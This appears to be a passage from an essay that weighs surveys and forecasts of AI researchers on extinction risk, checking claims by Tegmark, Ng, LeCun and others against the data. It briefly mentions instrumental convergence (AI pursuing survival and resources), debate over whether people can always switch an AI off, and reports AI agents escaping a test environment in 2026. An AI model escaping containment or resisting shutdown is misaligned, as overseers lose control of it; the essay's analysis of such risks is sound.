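The 5% estimate is stable, but the forecast dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 the combined forecast put the chance that machines could do every task by 2047 at 50%. When the question was about every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. The date for every task hardly changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years closer in the 14 months that included the launch of ChatGPT, apparently because researchers learned a lot from a product that was open to the public.

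In 2022 and 2023 Grace also asked directly for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person got one version of the question at random. In 2023 the median was 5% for the version about an outcome caused by future AI advances, 5% for the same version with a 100-year limit, and 10% for the version about an outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI.

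This is odd, because a catastrophe caused by losing control is only one kind of AI catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all kinds together. But the difference is smaller than it looks. In the general version, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 51% in the version about control. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, moving that share past one half was enough to double the median.

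These surveys count against the third premise of the credential objection, that people who build AI see no realistic path to a machine that could threaten humanity. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The figure was similar (56%) among researchers with more than 10,000 citations, but lower (48%) among those with at least 20 years in their field.

The respondents only partly agreed with Hawking, however. In the same survey, 68% thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, and 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. A typical respondent seems to have thought that the public was worried for the wrong reasons, but that there was still about a 5% chance of disaster.

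### "Half of AI researchers"

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (April 2023) asked readers to imagine that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. He wrote that half of AI researchers gave AI at least the same chance, citing the 2022 survey.

Tegmark's figure matches the version of the question about losing control, which 162 people answered with a median of 10%. About 81 of them therefore answered 10% or more. The 149 people who got the general version had a median of 5%. Tegmark also wrote "human extinction", although the question included permanent disempowerment. Melanie Mitchell, who debated him in Toronto two months later, checked the claim and did not find the survey convincing.

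Eighty-one people sounds like very few, but the number is less of a problem than it seems. Grace chose at random who got each version, so the 162 should resemble everyone who took the survey. The standard error for a share of one half is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 162) ≈ 0.039, or about 4 points.

The share among all 738 respondents was therefore probably between 42% and 58%. Answers to a separate question support this estimate. Of the 559 respondents who gave probabilities for different long-run outcomes, 48% put at least 10% on an extremely bad one.

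Nonresponse is a much bigger problem, because about 83% of those invited did not reply. The true share of researchers who would give 10% or more could be anywhere from 8.5%, if none of the nonrespondents would, to 91.5%, if all of them would. Neither extreme is plausible, but the claim about "half of AI researchers" depends on an assumption about how the nonrespondents would have answered.

Grace, in *FAQ*, gives several good reasons to think that non-response did not distort the answers much. Her invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk, she paid people $50 in 2023, and 95% of those who started that survey finished it. People who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5% as everyone else, so a rush of worried specialists can't explain the result. She is less sure what her respondents feared, and concedes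 that many may have had outcomes other than literal extinction in mind, which is a fair criticism of Tegmark's wording.

In the larger 2023 sample, the share giving at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question. A fair summary would have been "between two fifths and a half of those who replied." AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also thanks Tegmark, among others, for his help. His help is no reason to doubt the answers, but readers should know about it when he cites that series of surveys.

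Another weakness in his comparison is that astronomers would calculate the asteroid's path from repeated measurements, and their estimates would converge as it approached. AI researchers had no such calculation, and their answers ranged from near certainty of disaster to near certainty of a wonderful future.

### What the questions leave out

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required people to assume machines would one day outperform humans at everything. The question about long-run outcomes did require that assumption, but the direct questions about extinction did not, and respondents gave slightly higher estimates on those.

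Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and the results support him on this point. Only about 10% said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Grace cites the same figure to show that committed safety researchers did not dominate the survey. Both are right, since most respondents were neither campaigners nor people who had studied the question.

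Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from organisations connected with effective altruism, the movement LeCun blames for much of the alarm. Grace replied that such funding was easy to find, so she had little reason to please anybody, and that much of the money raised for the survey was for paying respondents. A funder could still influence which questions a researcher thinks worth asking, even if nobody adjusts the answers.

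In the newest large survey of AI researchers, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They did not ask for probabilities because they considered such requests misleading, since they treat researchers as if they had special access to the future. Only 3% of respondents named existential risk, and another 4% mentioned alignment and control. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

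They presented the 3% as a corrective to the attention extinction gets. But a person can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The two surveys therefore don't contradict each other, although the 3% does make the 5% look less serious. Someone who really believed there was a one in twenty chance that everyone would die might be expected to mention it first. Perhaps many of Grace's respondents gave a number because she asked for one and thought little about it afterwards.

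The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues also has weaknesses. They invited 99,516 authors, of whom 7,595 started the survey, and used 4,260 sets of answers. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started. Grace counts only the answers they used and puts the rate at 4%. They ran the survey in June and July 2024, so even the newest survey describes what researchers thought more than two years ago.

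When surveyed, AI researchers and the British public picked the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. A member of the public who deferred to the researchers about harms would therefore have kept much the same worries. The groups differed much more about benefits. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, against 28% of the public.

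### Experts who had not heard the argument

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 experts what they knew and believed about AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Most respondents were academics who had published at a leading machine learning conference. About a tenth were safety researchers, many reached through a fellowship programme. Field invited 1,090 people, so only about one in ten replied.

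Of these experts, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two are consistent, because people can exaggerate a risk that is still serious enough to warrant researchers' concern.

More surprisingly, most of the experts were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the usual name for Omohundro's argument about survival and resources. Hawking had explained the argument to the public on Reddit ten years earlier, in 2015. Field writes in his summary that only 21% of the experts had heard of it, but in his detailed results, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and the other 37% knew at least a little.

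Many of the experts Field surveyed had apparently not come across a central part of the case for AI danger, although the credential objection assumes that people who build AI have considered that case and found it weak. The least concerned experts also tended to know the least about such ideas. Field takes this as a sign that better explanations would help, but people who are already worried may know more because they have more reason to read about safety. The safety researchers knew slightly less than the other experts about some standard machine learning methods.

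The groups also disagreed about whether people could "always just turn off" an AI that behaved badly. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9. The safety researchers were nearly unanimous, but there were only about ten of them. The academics' average was close to the middle of the scale, so as a group they were undecided, which does not fit well with the idea that their profession has examined the danger and dismissed it.

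### Specialists against skilled forecasters

Researchers have also compared AI experts with superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting other events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. Grace and colleagues give these median probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
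|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The AI experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters had the best forecasting records, which a sceptic could cite as a reason to trust their lower estimate. But they earned those records on questions that resolved fairly soon, and nobody has a record on questions about the year 2100. The AI experts may have been biased if worry drew some of them to the subject. The two groups' ranges overlap slightly because the experts' median was so uncertain.

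People's estimates of small probabilities depend heavily on how the question is asked. In one experiment by the tournament's researchers, some people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that it can't easily explain why so many of her respondents gave 10% or more. Still, if the examples and answer format can change estimates that much, the difference between 3% and 5% means little.

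The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their forecasts from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

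For a far larger catastrophe, in which AI led to the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median expert gave these probabilities:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI remains a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Much of the disagreement about catastrophe may therefore come from disagreement about how capable AI will become. Two people who agree about what each kind of machine might do could still give different estimates of the risk: 2% if they expect only better assistants, and 10% if they expect machines that surpass people.

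Axios reported that Evan Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. He is much more pessimistic than the median expert on the panel, who gave a 5% chance by 2050, assuming rapid progress, to a catastrophe that most of humanity could survive. Hubinger may know things that the panel does not, but a listener who wants to defer to specialists still has to choose which ones.

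### Scoring forecasts of capability

Goldman's advice to judge experts by their track records is hard to follow here because few of the many statements about the future in this dispute have a date and a result that anyone can check. The table includes statements by Ng, LeCun and Tegmark that come closest to meeting that standard. It omits Hawking because he made no dated forecast that can be scored.

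| Speaker | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ng, 2023 | No "realistic risk of AI escape" | Wrong. OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment in July 2026 |
| Ng, 2023 | Human-level AI is perhaps fifty years away | Open until about 2073, but looking too slow |
| LeCun, 2018 | Human-level AI might be 50 or 100 years away | Open until at least 2068, but looking too slow |
| LeCun, 2023 | More controllable designs will replace today's kind of language model within five years | Open until 2028. The leading systems are still language models |
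| Tegmark, 2023 | Superintelligence is closer than most people's retirement | Open for decades |

Ng's prediction was the most clearly wrong, although the escape did not lead to the world domination he had linked it with. He had also admitted in 2016 that nobody could predict the next breakthrough.

The view that the long forecasts expected progress to be too slow is a judgment rather than a measured result. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and in November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. LeCun could answer that these achievements involve language and symbols, while his forecast was always about machines that understand the physical world as a teenager does. He could still be right if that takes another forty years.

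Tegmark's record looks better partly because his predictions were less risky. In the same 2023 article, he wrote that superintelligence would probably follow within a year of AI that could do most intellectual work. He took that from a forecasting site he called "reputable", without saying that it was Metaculus, which his FLI colleague Anthony Aguirre had helped to create. Nobody can check the claim until people agree that AI can do most intellectual work. He also invited sceptics to name in public the tasks that AI would never do, which was a good test, since anyone who answered "prove a great theorem" would have been proved wrong within four years.

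Hawking's advice on Reddit to distrust confident forecasters was good. Following it kept him from making mistakes, but it also left him no record that would justify trusting him about the next twenty years. He argued from physics, without giving a date, that computers could in principle exceed human intelligence, and that claim has gained support, at least in mathematics.

The conference authors provide a fairer test than a few famous men, because Grace and colleagues surveyed them about 39 tasks in 2023. The conference authors gave 33 of these at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. One of the six exceptions was solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, with no further human help. In October 2026 an OpenAI model solved or made progress on hundreds of open problems, mostly after a single prompt, and the Riemann hypothesis is a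 Millennium Prize problem. The conference authors' date for an even chance was therefore at least seven years too late.

One task becoming feasible early doesn't prove that the researchers were bad forecasters. If their dates were well judged, half of the tasks should become feasible before the predicted date and half after it. But between 2022 and 2023 they moved their dates for 21 of 32 tasks earlier, which suggests that their previous dates had generally been too late. Between 2016 and 2022, they had moved the dates for most of the original 2016 tasks later.

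Many specialists also doubted the approach AI companies have taken. In a survey of 475 AAAI members cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce human-level general AI. Only 27% of Field's experts agreed that existing methods could produce AI better at science than the best human scientists. These researchers may still be right, because nobody has built a machine that does everything people do. But AI has advanced a long way using the approach they doubted, which is a reason to be cautious about accepting similar doubts from them based on their credentials alone.

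None of this shows that physicists forecast AI better than the people who build it. Wilczek's forecast was no bolder than LeCun's, and neither building AI nor studying physics has given people a clear advantage in predicting when AI will advance.

### Why nobody can score the catastrophe

If a forecast of AI capability proves too high or too low, people can record the error. Nobody would survive to confirm a correct forecast of extinction, and an incorrect one can't be distinguished from a near miss until its date has passed.

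Even then, survival is weak evidence against a moderate forecast. Suppose that a pessimist gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, and a sceptic gives no chance at all. A listener thinks each is equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the decade, the sceptic had given that result 100% and the pessimist 90%. The listener's confidence in the sceptic should become

100 ÷ (100 + 90) ≈ 53%.

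Ten years without a catastrophe would raise confidence in the optimist by three points. If the pessimist had said 50%, that confidence would rise to about 67%, so bolder forecasts are easier to test. Telangana Today's *50 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity* (2023) reported that number from Tegmark, two years before his 90%. Neither figure was reported with a date, so no number of years without a catastrophe can refute either one.

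Ng's opposite view is just as hard to test. In June 2023, the week after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, he wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he respected some of the scientists who had signed it but did not "get" the danger. Humanity has survived since then, but both he and most of the signatories would have predicted that.

Accurate predictions about AI capabilities don't show that someone is right about safety either. Tegmark could be right that machines will soon surpass people but wrong that people will lose control of them. LeCun could be right that engineers will make the machines safe, even if progress is much faster than he expects. A good record on capabilities is still some reason to listen to a person about safety, because fast progress leaves less time to prepare.

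Forecasts of smaller harms can be checked sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also forecast losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected losses of $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the forecasts are $46 billion and $70 billion.
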